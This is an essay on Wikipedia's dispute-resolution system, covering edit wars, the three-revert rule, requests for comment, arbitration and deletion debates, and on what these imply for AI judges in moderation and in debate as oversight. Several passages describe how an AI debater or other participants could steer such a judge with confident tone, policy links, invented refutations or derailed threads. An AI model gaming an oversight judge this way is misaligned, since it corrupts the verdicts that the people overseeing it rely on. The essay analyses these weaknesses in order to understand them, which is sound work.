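# What Wikipedia's Dispute Resolution Teaches About AI Judges of Argument

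## How Wikipedia settles disputes, and what an AI judge would be asked to decide

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and most changes appear immediately. The English edition has more than six million pages, but only about ten thousand people edit it regularly, according to Grisel's *Canceling Disputes* (2023). They disagree all the time about facts, wording, sources and one another. They have no editor-in-chief, so over more than two decades they have built their own system for settling disputes. Most of its records are public.

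Online platforms now use AI systems to screen what people post, and researchers test them as judges of debates between other AI systems. Both jobs require deciding which contributions to an argument deserve consideration and which only obstruct the discussion. Wikipedia's editors have long made such decisions under written rules. The rules described here are those of the English edition as of 2024.

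### One sentence, from edit to arbitration

In October 2010 two Wikipedia editors, DGaw and Dmcq, disagreed about the opening sentence of the article "Climate change denial". *I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021), a study of disagreements on Wikipedia, reproduces the exchange. The sentence defined the phrase as a term for "attempts to downplay" the scale of global warming, its importance or the human part in it, and singled out financial and other sectional interests as motives. DGaw changed this to a term for "those said to be downplaying" it. About four hours later Dmcq restored the old wording.

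A revert is an edit that undoes all or part of another editor's change. Nobody rules on the dispute at this stage. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it, so the article stands as the last person left it. Editors are supposed to explain each change in a short note called the edit summary. In his or her summary, Dmcq complained of "two lots of infuding". DGaw asked what "infuding" was on the talk page, where editors discuss the article's content, but Dmcq didn't know either.

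The real disagreement became clear there. DGaw thought the sentence made Wikipedia itself accuse "denialists" of having certain motives, when it should have attributed the accusation to the people who use the term. Dmcq replied that the next sentence already attributed it, without blurring what the article was about.

Both were arguing about neutral point of view (NPOV), Wikipedia's policy that articles represent fairly, and in proportion, the significant views found in reliable sources. Proportion depends on a view's prominence in those sources, not on how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and state uncontested facts directly. A view that almost nobody holds stays out of general articles, even if it is true, until reliable sources take it up. Editors cannot agree to set the policy aside. The standard is therefore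 faithfulness to published sources, which usually but not always coincides with truth.

Suppose DGaw and Dmcq had kept arguing. On the talk page, only the editors who turn up can settle the matter, and they do it by consensus. To reach consensus on Wikipedia, editors are meant to weigh the quality of the arguments in light of policy and look for a compromise that meets legitimate objections. They need neither unanimity nor a majority. "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight, however many people write it.

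When exactly two editors are stuck, either can ask for a third opinion, which is nonbinding advice from a neutral outsider. They can also post at a noticeboard where people who know a particular policy gather, such as the ones for neutrality and fringe theories. The dispute resolution noticeboard is closer to mediation, with volunteers who steer the discussion toward a compromise. According to its FAQ, it takes only content disputes that the parties have already discussed extensively. Participation is voluntary here too, and the volunteers cannot impose a text.

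A request for comment (RfC) brings more people into a dispute through a public discussion, and a bot notifies editors who have signed up to hear about such discussions. After about 30 days, an uninvolved editor, called the closer, often ends the discussion with a statement of the consensus. The closer is the nearest thing to a judge of argument in Wikipedia's dispute process. But according to *Advice on closing discussions*, a non-binding Wikipedia essay, closers only describe what the participants have decided. Editors call it a supervote when a closer substitutes a personal view.

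Describing the outcome still takes considerable judgment. The closer gives more weight to arguments with a firm basis in policy and less to superficial ones, such as a comment that merely agrees with the previous editor. The closer excludes arguments that rest on a misunderstanding of policy or don't address the question. The number of editors on each side matters mostly where a policy needs interpreting. As a very rough guide, discussions that split between 30 and 70 percent end in "no consensus", and the strength of the arguments matters more as the split nears either boundary. For the most contentious questions, the essay recommends a panel, typically of three administrators.

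If an RfC on the climate sentence ended without consensus, the usual result would be to keep the text as it was before the disputed change. Dmcq would then win the dispute with DGaw, even though nobody had found that Dmcq was right. Some areas have the opposite default. For example, when editors cannot agree on contentious material about living people, they often remove it.

### When the argument becomes the problem

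If the two editors had kept undoing each other's changes instead of discussing them, they would have been in an edit war. Edit wars are handled by administrators, experienced editors chosen by the community who can block others from editing. They have one clear-cut rule to apply, the three-revert rule, which forbids an editor from undoing others' changes to a single page more than three times within 24 hours. Reverts are counted per person, so using a second account does not get around the limit, and a fourth revert just after the 24 hours end will usually count against the editor too. A first violation commonly leads to a 24-hour block.

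The three-revert rule has exemptions, such as undoing obvious vandalism or removing badly sourced claims about living people, but being right about the content isn't one of them. Wikipedia's edit warring page explicitly rejects the defense "My edits were right, so it wasn't edit warring". Editors also aren't entitled to three reverts a day. Administrators can block someone who stays within that limit if they think that person is edit warring.

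Most bad conduct is harder to count than reverts. Wikipedia's guideline on disruptive editing defines it as a pattern of edits that hinders improving an article or building the encyclopedia, whatever the editor's intent. Even well-meaning editors may face sanctions if they cannot follow the rules and take up more of other people's time than the community will tolerate. One form of disruption is tendentious editing, in which an editor keeps pushing a point for an extended time despite opposition from others. The guideline protects editors who add minority views, provided that they cite reliable sources and keep the views in proportion. It also allows for honest mistakes, such as when someone misreads a source, defends the error briefly and then concedes.

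Under these definitions, disruption is a pattern of edits that may each look harmless, so an AI judge that sees a single message cannot reliably detect it. Politeness is also weak evidence that an editor is not disruptive, because the guideline lists avoiding personal attacks as one way disruptive editors escape notice. Other ways include spreading edits over a long period and keeping to talk pages, where they do no direct damage to an article but stop others from agreeing on how to improve it.

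A complaint about conduct starts with a polite message on the other editor's talk page and then moves to an administrators' noticeboard. The last step is the Arbitration Committee, which makes final, binding decisions on serious conduct disputes. Editors elect its fifteen members for terms of one to three years. The committee first checks that the parties have tried everything else; Grisel notes that a typical case goes on for months or years before reaching it. A majority of the active members decides the outcome, which can range from a reprimand to an indefinite ban.

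Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee has handled disputes even smaller than a quarrel over one sentence about climate change. Charles Darwin and Abraham Lincoln were both born on February 12, 1809, and editors fought over whether Darwin's biography should mention the coincidence. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) traces the dispute through two polls, comments from outside editors, a request for mediation and finally arbitration, where the parties submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors for a month for failing to cooperate with others, and barred one of them from articles about either man. They did not rule on whether the shared birthday belonged in the article, so other editors could keep arguing about it.

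### Content rulings and conduct rulings

A content ruling is a decision about which claim or text is right, while a conduct ruling is about whether a participant behaved acceptably. Wikipedia's dispute resolution page classes a dispute as one about conduct if no substantive disagreement would remain once an editor stopped misbehaving, and as one about content if the main trouble is that two editors cannot agree on what an article should contain. Under Wikipedia's arbitration policy, the Arbitration Committee does not rule on content, though it may propose ways for the community to settle a content question.

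The Committee leaves the original question open partly because of its history. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, set it up in 2003 to take over the unpleasant job of banning people. Wikipedia also relies on consensus, and a binding verdict would freeze a text that editors expect to revise as new sources and arguments turn up. Hoffman and Mehra, who are law professors, argue that an open encyclopedia needs some friction over content, so its dispute system works by removing the people who make argument impossible and sending the rest back to argue. Another reason is probably practical, since the Committee's fifteen elected volunteers have no special expertise in subjects as different as climatology and the history of Poland.

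Conduct and content are harder to separate than the policy suggests. The disruptive editing guideline counts misrepresenting reliable sources as disruption, and an arbitrator cannot tell whether someone has misrepresented a book without checking the book. Conduct rulings also affect content. If the Committee bans the most active editors on one side of a dispute, the other side can write the article more easily. It therefore matters whom the Committee sanctions and why, and researchers have collected statistics on this.

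### What an AI judge might have to do

An AI judge here means an AI system that rates arguments, picks the winner of a debate, or decides which contributions are admitted. It can be used for moderation, where it applies a forum's rules to what people write and flags, hides or removes whatever breaks them. This work resembles that of Wikipedia's administrators.

The other place is debate as oversight, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. People increasingly want to supervise AI systems on questions they cannot easily check themselves, such as whether a long piece of computer code contains a hidden fault. In the basic form, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, take turns defending their answers and can attack what the other has said. The judge, a person or another AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Developers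 can then train the debaters by rewarding the winner. The method assumes that a judge can recognize a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

A judge in either setting may get one of three tasks, and evidence about one task does not necessarily apply to the others.

The judge of an ordinary debate has to say which side is right, which is a ruling on content. Wikipedia is a poor guide to making such rulings because it gives no single editor the authority to make them. A third opinion is only advice, closers are supposed to report other people's decisions, and arbitrators must not rule on content.

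A good argument can have a false conclusion, so rating an argument's quality is different from judging whether its conclusion is true. Closers routinely rate the quality of arguments. Their position is also something like a debate judge's, because they often know far less about the subject than participants who have spent dozens or hundreds of hours on it. The closing essay advises closers to study the background and reread the policies before they decide, but a debate judge may not have that opportunity.

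To strike a contribution is to remove it from a debate or tell the judge to disregard it. The closest practice on Wikipedia is when a closer drops an argument from the analysis. A judge might strike a contribution because it is unwarranted or because it is disruptive. An unwarranted contribution lacks the support or relevance that the rules of the discussion require. A disruptive one obstructs the discussion or the work, whether or not it is true. The closing essay gives more support to the first ground than the second. It recommends against treating point-of-view pushing as a separate reason to discount an argument, because closers would find it so difficult to classify neutrally. An AI judge asked to strike disruptive contributions would therefore have to make a classification that experienced editors try to avoid when they close a discussion.

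Judging who is right, who behaved properly and who argued better are separate tasks that can favor different editors. Suppose an editor adds to Darwin's biography, for the fourth time in an afternoon and without explanation, that he and Lincoln were born on the same day. The claim is true, but the editor could be blocked for repeatedly inserting it. A second editor, citing a biography they misread, politely suggests once on the talk page that Lincoln was a year older, which is false but breaks no rule. A judge of which side is right should favor the first editor. A judge of conduct should favor the second, and a judge of arguments might too, since the second editor at least offered a source.

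Even when an edit warrior's claim is true, Wikipedia's arbitrators can ban the editor without much harm to the article, because plenty of other editors remain to make the same point in a better way. A debate between two AI systems has no other participants to do this. If the judge strikes the only statement of a true claim because the debater behaved badly in making it, the judge may reach the wrong verdict.

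### What "fair" means

Here, a judge is fair if its decisions are accurate, equally accurate for both sides, and hard for the participants to steer.

The meaning of accuracy depends on the judge's task. If the judge says which side is right, accuracy means picking the true answer, and researchers can measure it on questions whose answers they already know. If the judge strikes contributions, accuracy means applying the rules correctly, and researchers can often measure it only against what experienced people decided in similar cases. Those people may have been wrong or biased. Ratings of argument quality have the same weakness, perhaps more so.

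Equal accuracy needs its own check because an average can hide bias. A judge that gets 90 out of 100 cases right is biased if all ten mistakes go against newcomers, or against whoever spoke second, but its overall score is the same as if the mistakes fell evenly on both sides. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal results. When one side breaks the rules more often, an accurate judge will rule against it more often.

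Resistance to steering is a judge's ability to withstand attempts to influence its decision by means other than better arguments. On Wikipedia, participants may canvass, which means notifying selected people to sway the outcome of a discussion. They may deceptively use an extra account, called a sockpuppet, or raise the same issue at one noticeboard after another until somebody gives the answer they want. Against an AI judge, they could also try a confident tone, sheer length, or a well-timed accusation that the opponent is being disruptive. A judge can do well on ordinary cases and still give way to such tactics, so researchers have to test it against participants who are trying to win unfairly.

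## What records of reverted edits show about edit wars

Wikipedia saves every version of every article, along with who saved it and when. Researchers can use computers to search these records for edit wars across millions of articles, without reading what the editors were fighting about. An automatic judge could use the same records. It would be cheap to run, and its judgments would not depend on anyone's opinions.

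### Detecting an edit war

A program first finds the reverts by computing a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the full text of each version of an article. Identical texts have identical hashes, so if version 12 has the same hash as version 10, whoever saved version 12 has reverted the author of version 11. The program ignores cases where editors revert themselves.

Counting reverts is not enough to identify an edit war, because editors also revert vandalism. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) reports about 1,750 reverts in the history of "Benjamin Franklin", an article that had developed peacefully, but only about 1,150 in the history of the bitterly disputed "Israel and the apartheid analogy".

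To tell fights from cleanup, the same group devised a controversy measure called M. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, calculate it as follows:

1. Find every pair of editors who have each reverted the other. This removes most vandalism, since vandals seldom revert back.
2. Give each pair a weight equal to the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. Administrators tend to ban vandals before they make many edits, so a vandal who does fight back adds little.
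3. Drop the heaviest pair, so that a feud between two people does not look like a war over the whole article.
4. Add up the remaining weights.
5. Multiply by E, the number of editors who have taken part in any mutual revert.

As a formula,

$$M = E \times \sum_{\text{all pairs but the heaviest}} \min(N^{d}, N^{r})$$

where $N^{r}$ is the number of edits to the article by the editor who reverts and $N^{d}$ the number by the editor whose work disappears.

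Suppose Ana has made 200 edits to an article, Ben 120, Carla 50 and Dev 10. Ana and Ben have reverted each other, and so have Ana and Carla, and Ben and Dev. The pairs' weights are the smaller edit count in each, so 120, 50 and 10. Without the heaviest, the weights sum to 60, and multiplying by the four editors involved gives an M of 240. If Emil, who has made 40 edits, and Carla then revert each other, the sum rises to 100 and E to five, so M rises to 500. If only Ana and Ben had reverted each other, M would be zero no matter how many times they did it.

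Scores are comparable only when researchers define E the same way. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) describes it as the total number of editors involved in the article. If 300 people had edited Ana's article, her original score would be 18,000 instead of 240.

Sumi and colleagues checked the measure by reading random samples of 30 articles at different scores. They judged 8 of the 30 controversial at an M of about 50, 18 at 1,000 and 29 at 5,600. They chose 1,000 as the cutoff, so quite a few articles just above it are peaceful. M is more accurate at the top of the scale. Across five languages, 95 percent of the 30 highest-scoring articles in each were controversial, compared with 61 percent of the 30 most edited. Counting mutual reverts alone reached 92 percent, which accounts for most of the improvement.

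Yasseri and colleagues also asked four people to sort 60 articles into peaceful and controversial. The judges looked for signs such as rants, accusations and talk of banning someone. They agreed closely with one another, and M matched their judgments nearly as well as they matched each other's. This is good evidence that M detects quarrels, but the judges were not asked to decide who had started a quarrel or who was right.

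### How edit wars develop

Serious edit wars are rare. Of the English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles in January 2010, about 12,000 scored above 1,000 and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Which articles are most contested depends partly on who is editing. When Yasseri and colleagues compared the 100 most contested articles in four languages, 67 of the English ones were not on the German, French or Spanish lists.

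M hardly ever falls, because old reverts stay in an article's history. An article that has been quiet for years can still have a high score, so the 2012 study looked at how fast M grew as edits accumulated. It found three patterns. In the article on the Muhammad cartoons that the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten published, M climbed quickly and then leveled off as editors reached a consensus. "Iran" repeatedly alternated between edit wars and calm. In "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama", editors never reached even a temporary consensus.

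Most controversial articles follow either the first pattern or the last. All those scoring above a million have never-ending wars, partly because the score only accumulates and so ends up highest where the fighting never stops. Wars can also restart without any news to provoke them. In a sample of 44 articles about settled facts and concepts, a new war broke out after about 1,300 edits on average. Newcomers who dislike the agreed text may be one cause, according to the study.

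A few editors do most of the fighting. On many articles, five pairs of editors account for more than half of M. Their share drops below half only on articles with M above 1,000 and more than 10,000 edits, where new editors keep joining the dispute as others leave. The formula exaggerates this concentration somewhat because it gives the most weight to pairs of prolific editors.

Yasseri and colleagues also read some of the arguments on talk pages. They got the impression that the same few editors argued back and forth, hardly ever changed their minds, and rarely settled a debate on its merits. More often, they thought, debates ended because an outsider intervened, people got tired, or one side clearly outnumbered the other. They did not count how often each happened. But if they are right, the text that survives an edit war is poor evidence of who had the better argument.

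Long talk pages are a fairly good sign of conflict in English Wikipedia, but not in some other languages. In English, talk-page length had a correlation of 0.54 with M, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hungarian editors mostly fought in the articles themselves, reverting each other with little or no discussion. The Spanish edition had the longest talk pages relative to its articles, but discussions there, as in the Czech edition, were generally more cooperative. An AI judge that had learned from English Wikipedia to treat long discussions as a sign of trouble would miss Hungarian edit wars and mistake cooperative Spanish discussions for conflict.

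Even the English pattern may be out of date. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) followed English Wikipedia up to July 2025. They found that participation in discussion and governance had declined relative to article editing, and that a shrinking core of editors did a growing share of the governance work.

### The three-revert rule as an automatic judge

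The three-revert rule comes closest to a conduct judge that only counts reverts. It sets the same limit for all editors, whatever their expertise, and they can tell in advance whether they are about to break it. Because the rule doesn't depend on the content of the edits, nobody can get around it with a clever argument about the subject.

According to Wikipedia's edit warring page, no software detects violations of the three-revert rule, so somebody has to notice and report them. The rule also covers partial reverts, which the hash method can miss. If an editor deletes a disputed sentence and adds a comma elsewhere, the new text's hash won't match that of any earlier version. Someone also has to read the edit to judge whether one of the rule's exemptions applies.

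The bigger weakness is that the rule counts reverts per person, so a larger group gets more of them. If Ruth adds a sentence to an article and Sam removes it, they can keep restoring and removing it until each has made three reverts. Sam runs out first, because Ruth's original addition was not a revert, and her sentence stays up for the rest of the day. But if Sam has an ally, Tom, then Tom can remove the sentence a fourth time. Ruth can't restore it without breaking the rule, while Tom still has two reverts left. Sam's side now wins, although the sentence and the arguments for it are the same.

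In some disputed areas, Wikipedia sets a stricter limit of one revert per editor in 24 hours, but the larger side keeps its advantage because two editors can still make twice as many reverts as one.

Tom's revert may strengthen Sam's case. The edit warring page advises editors to leave a needed revert to somebody else, whose unprompted agreement "would then demonstrate consensus for the action". That is reasonable if Tom came across the article by chance, but the edit history looks the same if Sam asked him for help by private message. If Tom is Sam's sockpuppet, the limit applies to their combined reverts, but nobody can enforce it that way until somebody works out that both accounts belong to one person. Administrators can still step in, but they have to use the judgment that a simple count was supposed to make unnecessary.

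A debate between two AI systems would be easier to police than an open forum, because the judge knows which side each participant is on. The judge could limit interruptions or objections by side instead of by speaker. A forum moderator would first have to work out who is allied with whom, probably by reading what they write, and would then no longer be blind to content.

### Why well-connected editors lose fewer edits

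Having allies may affect whose edits survive even when nobody comes near the three-revert limit. *Testing Coleman's Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism* (Piskorski and Gorbatâi, 2017) used Wikipedia to test the sociologist James Coleman's argument that people in close-knit groups have more reason to punish rule-breakers, because others in the group will see the punishment and reward those who carry it out. Fewer people should then break the rules.

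An earlier version of the study appears in the doctoral dissertation *Social Structure and Mechanisms of Collective Production* (Gorbatâi, 2012). It follows about 30,000 editors who had made at least 25 edits, month by month through 2005. Two editors count as connected if they worked on the same article in the same month, excluding articles with 25 or more registered editors. The main measure is density, the share of possible pairs among an editor's collaborators that have also worked together. For example, four collaborators form six possible pairs, so if three of those pairs have worked together, the density is 0.5.

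Editors in dense, tightly knit networks had fewer edits undone by other people, not counting the cleanup of vandalism. In the dissertation's models, a density of one was associated with 11 to 24 percent fewer undos than a density of zero. Editors with more collaborators, however, had more edits undone.

Grisel points out that the finding can be read in two opposite ways. Closely connected editors may know the rules better and break fewer of them, so others have less reason to undo their work. Or their connections may protect them, because other editors hesitate to challenge them, and when someone does, their friends step in.

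The dissertation has some support for each reading. Editors in dense networks also undid other people's work 19 to 34 percent less often, which fits the first. But third parties restored these editors' work after an undo 21 to 36 percent more often, which fits the second. Editors in dense networks were not especially likely to restore other people's work in general, but they favored people who had themselves restored someone else's. One editor told the researchers that people from other articles were "kinda looking out for me", and promised to do the same for them.

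Under Coleman's theory, this is a reward for enforcing the rules, but it could equally be an exchange of favors. The data can't show which, because nobody judged whether each undone edit deserved to be undone. The study treats every undo as a violation by whoever did the undoing, unless it removed vandalism. Many editors would object to that, since one of Wikipedia's most widely cited essays encourages them to revert changes they find unacceptable and then discuss them. Another possible explanation is that close-knit groups work on quiet subjects, which the models can't rule out because they don't control for topic.

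Connected editors' clean records are useful evidence for an AI judge if those editors really behave better. But if their friends protect them, a judge that relies on those records will favor insiders while appearing accurate. Grisel suspected that friends were protecting them and looked for evidence of this in arbitration cases.

### What revert records cannot show

A revert isn't necessarily a sign of conflict. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) examined bots, the programs that do routine work on Wikipedia, and treated reverts between them as disagreements. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis, looked at what the bots were doing, and found that the great majority of these reverts were routine and often cooperative work. In one of their examples, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions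 by earlier bots in March 2013. These were links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's editors had approved their removal beforehand.

Human reverts can mislead in the same way. Wikipedia tags edits that someone later reverted, but the tag does not show who reverted them. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), a study of newcomers, traced the reverts and found that many people were undoing their own mistakes, typically within a minute. Reverts by others took a median of 105 minutes. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that editors may also remove text for peaceful reasons, such as moving a controversy to its own article or taking a claim out until they find better sources.

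Checking a sample by hand can show how many apparent disputes are not real. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) looked for scientific disputes by finding papers that at least two editors had repeatedly added to and removed from an article within a week. Only 33 of the first 100 cases they checked were real disputes, mostly because the database of citation changes was unreliable. After they confirmed each change against the article's text, the figure rose to 88 of 100. Revert records also miss some conflicts, because editors can be hostile to each other on talk pages without changing each other's edits.

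Even a perfect record of edit wars would not show who was right. M takes the smaller of two edit counts, so swapping the reverter and the reverted leaves the score unchanged. Sam and Tom's reverts look the same whether they removed a true, well-sourced sentence or one that Ruth made up. An AI judge trained to predict reverts would learn which edits tend to survive on Wikipedia. Some survive because they are accurate, and others because the author has friends or the opponents gave up. The judge would have to read what the editors wrote to tell these apart.

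## What records of neutrality disputes and discussions show about how arguments are weighed

Wikipedia's discussions are public, like its edits, and include the reasons people gave. Many also have a recorded outcome, so a program can learn to predict which side will win. An AI judge trained this way would learn whatever decides discussions on Wikipedia, including things that have little to do with the quality of the arguments.

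### Neutral wording and fair coverage

Editors who think an article breaks the NPOV policy can tag it with a banner saying its neutrality is disputed. In *Mind Your POV*, Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018) tested whether these tags work. They started with 7,464 articles listed as neutrality disputes in early 2013 and measured biased language by counting words from ten lists. One was Wikipedia's list of "words to watch", which includes "fortunately" and "notable". Others covered positive words, negative words and hedges such as "apparent".

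Their method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend before an event with the trend after it:

$$w = a + bt + D\,(c + dt)$$

Here $w$ is the share of an article's words that are on a given list, $t$ is time, counted in revisions, and $D$ is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. The starting level is $a$, the trend before the tag is $b$, any sudden jump is $c$, and the change in trend afterward is $d$. If biased words were already declining, only a steeper decline counts as an effect of the tag.

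The trend turned downward for nine of the ten lists. Forty revisions after the tag, articles had 5.4 percent fewer words to watch and 8.7 percent fewer strongly subjective words. The researchers also studied 4,378 editors whose wording someone else had corrected for neutrality. These editors used 13.5 percent fewer negative words afterward, and they also used fewer words from three other lists. Their use of words from the remaining six lists, including Wikipedia's own, did not change significantly. Talking with the person who corrected them made little difference. The articles therefore probably improved mostly because other people rewrote them.

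Pavalanathan and colleagues had no comparison group of similar articles without tags, so a burst of attention could have caused both the tag and the cleanup. They also note that their results don't show that a tag is necessary to reduce biased language.

A bigger problem is that word lists measure only tone. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* points out that the policy also requires due weight, Wikipedia's term for keeping views in proportion. Most quantitative studies ignore this requirement because it is much harder to measure. A program can find a loaded word from the article alone, but it needs the sources to find a missing viewpoint. Tone can also mislead, since calling someone a dictator may be biased in one article and an accurate summary of the sources in another. Cautious wording can itself break the policy, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round",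 which presents a fact as an opinion.

An AI judge trained on neutrality tags and corrections would learn to prefer calm wording. An article could improve its score by dropping every criticism of its subject, and a debater could win by keeping a measured tone while leaving out half the evidence. The 2025 guidance urges caution about using language models to evaluate neutrality, partly because most commercial models have been trained on Wikipedia.

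The guidance also warns against assuming that an editor who argues from one point of view is violating the policy. Articles tend to become more moderate as people with opposing views edit them. In research by Shi and colleagues that the guidance cites, politically mixed groups of editors had more constructive talk-page debates and produced better articles. A judge that struck every one-sided contribution would remove much of the material that editors combine into a balanced article. It would also be useless for debate as oversight, where each debater is assigned one side to argue.

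### How talk-page disputes escalate

De Kock and Vlachos studied the arguments themselves to learn what makes a disagreement constructive. Their dataset, WikiDisputes, contains talk-page conversations about articles that someone had tagged as inaccurate or not neutral. They counted a dispute as escalated if the editors failed to agree and asked a volunteer to mediate.

Their later work on dispute tactics, with the WikiTactics dataset, ranks ways of answering an opponent on a scale from name-calling to refutation. In the argument over the climate change sentence, Dmcq replied to DGaw that the next sentence already attributed the accusation. That reply belongs near the top of such a scale because it addresses DGaw's main objection. Calling DGaw a denialist would have been at the bottom. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024) predicts escalation from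 tactics like these and from signs of politeness, collaboration and style.

Escalation is a rough measure of how badly an argument went. Editors can ask for mediation only after extensive recent discussion, so a short dispute can't escalate, however nasty it is. If an editor gives up after two insults, the dispute counts as "not escalated", just as it would if the two sides had reached an agreement. But a dispute counts as escalated when two editors argue politely for a month and then ask for help. An AI judge that learned to treat escalation as failure would favor discussions in which somebody quits early.

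Even a reliable link between insults and escalation would not show that insults cause escalation, since some subjects may produce both. The scale of tactics is also limited because it describes only the form of a reply, and a refutation can address the opponent's central point and still be false. A judge that rewarded refutations without checking them would therefore favor debaters who are good at inventing them.

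### Citing policy to win an argument

Wikipedia editors often support an objection with a link to a policy. Kriplean, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2007), in *Community, Consensus, Coercion, Control*, studied how editors used these links. In a November 2006 copy of Wikipedia, they selected the talk pages with at least 250 revisions, which were only 0.3 percent of all talk pages but contained about half of all links to policies. From these pages, they took periods when both the article and its talk page were unusually busy, and closely read the discussions from 69 of these periods, each 10 to 100 pages long.

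Editors often applied the same rule differently. Wikipedia bans original research, which includes conclusions that no published source has drawn. On one talk page, editors decided that the ban stopped them from calculating an average from government data. On another, an editor insisted that simple deduction was not original research.

Because the rules leave this much room, editors can use them in what Kriplean and colleagues call power plays, attempts to claim legitimate control over an article. The seven most common kinds were:

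- limiting what the article is about
- presenting an earlier consensus as final
- claiming that one group's reading of the rules counts for more
- using a contributor's traits or record for or against them
- threatening sanctions
- pointing to how other articles do it
- discrediting a source

In one case, a newcomer wanted an article on a scientific theory to also cover its social and religious impact. He cited NPOV and a guideline that editors should be bold. A regular editor compared him to "a kid just out of high school arguing points of constitutional law". The regulars also pointed out that, before he arrived, they had agreed to limit the article to the science. Neither reply addressed whether readers would expect the main article to cover this impact.

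Elsewhere, the main author of a philosophy article belittled a newcomer's suggestions and threatened to leave if people like the newcomer took over. This went against Wikipedia's rules on civility, newcomers and ownership of articles. After the newcomer backed down, the author admitted that the newcomer had a point and offered to make some changes. Kriplean and colleagues think editors tolerated this behavior because people who reliably write good articles are scarce. In other words, the author had social capital, which is influence that comes from standing and connections in the community. An AI judge trained on such outcomes would learn to apply the rules less strictly to valued members.

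These examples don't show how common abuse is, because the researchers chose the busiest discussions and did not count how often each power play occurred or succeeded. Their definition of a power play is also broad enough to include an editor who correctly cites the sourcing policy to keep a hoax out of an article, because that editor is claiming legitimate control over the article.

The rules may also have less community support than a link to them suggests. *Templates and sovereignty* argues that in five language editions, fairly small groups wrote many of the most important rules and then claimed that these reflected community consensus.

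An AI judge could easily learn to treat a policy link as a sign of a good argument, and debaters could easily exploit this. To prevent that, the judge would have to read the policy and check whether it applies to the case, as a careful Wikipedia editor does when closing a discussion.

### Why a third of requests for comment go unresolved

An RfC is supposed to bring outsiders into a deadlocked talk page discussion. Jane Im and colleagues studied 7,316 RfCs on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017, using a dataset that Im (2018) published as *rfc.sql*. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, closers formally ended about 57 percent of them. Participants settled roughly another 10 percent informally because they overwhelmingly agreed. The remaining third went stale, meaning that a bot removed the notice after 30 days with the question unresolved.

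The researchers also interviewed ten of Wikipedia's most frequent closers. From the interviews and the data, they identified several common reasons for failure. Some RfCs began with an unclear or deliberately biased question. In others, participants bickered until the thread became too long and tangled for anyone to want to close it. Some topics were too obscure to interest outsiders. Closers are volunteers, and too few are willing to take on hard cases.

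Im and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether an RfC would end in a resolution or go stale. It used more than 60 features, including the length of the discussion, the participants' experience and the amount of vulgarity and aggression. One week into a discussion, its predictions were right 75 percent of the time. About two thirds of RfCs were resolved, so always predicting a resolution would have been right about 67 percent of the time if the test cases had the same mix.

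The model can warn editors that a discussion needs help, but it doesn't predict which side should win. Using its warnings to judge the question itself would be a mistake. Because the old text usually survives a failed RfC, editors who like it can win by making the discussion unreadable. A judge that gave up on long, hostile threads or always returned "no consensus" on them would reward those editors.

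Better summaries might prevent some of these failures. WikiConference North America's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019) describes Wikum, a tool that lets people summarize a long discussion piece by piece. Early studies with eight editors who frequently close discussions suggested that it could help. An AI system could write such summaries much faster, but its choice of which arguments to include would influence the outcome.

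### Counting votes in deletion debates

Editors also debate whether an article should exist. One editor nominates it for deletion and explains why. For at least a week, others vote to keep or delete it and give their reasons. An administrator then decides the outcome, and isn't supposed to just count the votes. If there is no consensus, the article stays.

*Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) covers 369,592 of these debates from 2005 to 2018. When the vote wasn't tied, administrators sided with the majority 94.8 percent of the time. They almost never overruled a majority of two or more votes for deletion, or of four or more for keeping the article.

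Mayfield and Black also trained a model to predict the outcomes. Using only the text of the discussion, it was right 85.8 percent of the time. Adding the votes raised this to 93.5 percent, but a model given only the vote counts was about as accurate, so the text added little to what the votes already predicted.

Administrators may still weigh arguments, since many nominations are easy cases and the side with better arguments may usually attract more votes. But an AI judge could get more than 90 percent of these decisions right by counting votes, without understanding the arguments, and anyone could then sway it through canvassing or sockpuppets. A better test would use only the ties and the roughly 5 percent of cases where the administrator overruled the majority.

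Matching the administrator's decision doesn't guarantee being right, either. Lam and colleagues, whose earlier work Mayfield and Black summarize, looked for deleted articles that editors later re-created and kept articles that editors later nominated for deletion again. By this measure, larger groups with a mix of newcomers and veterans made better decisions, while biased administrators made worse ones. The measure is imperfect, since someone too obscure for an article in 2008 might be famous by 2018.

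The order of the votes may also matter. When the first vote was to keep the article, 62.2 percent of debates ended in keeping it, compared with 20.7 percent overall. When the first vote was to delete, 84.5 percent ended in deletion, compared with 63.9 percent overall. In an earlier study, Taraborelli and Ciampaglia found that later votes tended to follow early ones, which they called herding.

The comparison with all debates probably overstates the first vote's influence. Among votes cast at any point in a debate, votes to keep succeeded 64.0 percent of the time and votes to delete 82.0 percent, so first votes did about as well as the average vote. Late votes did worse, but they occur only in long debates, which are often contested. Mayfield and Black also warn that early votes may not influence anyone, since good articles may simply attract early votes to keep them.

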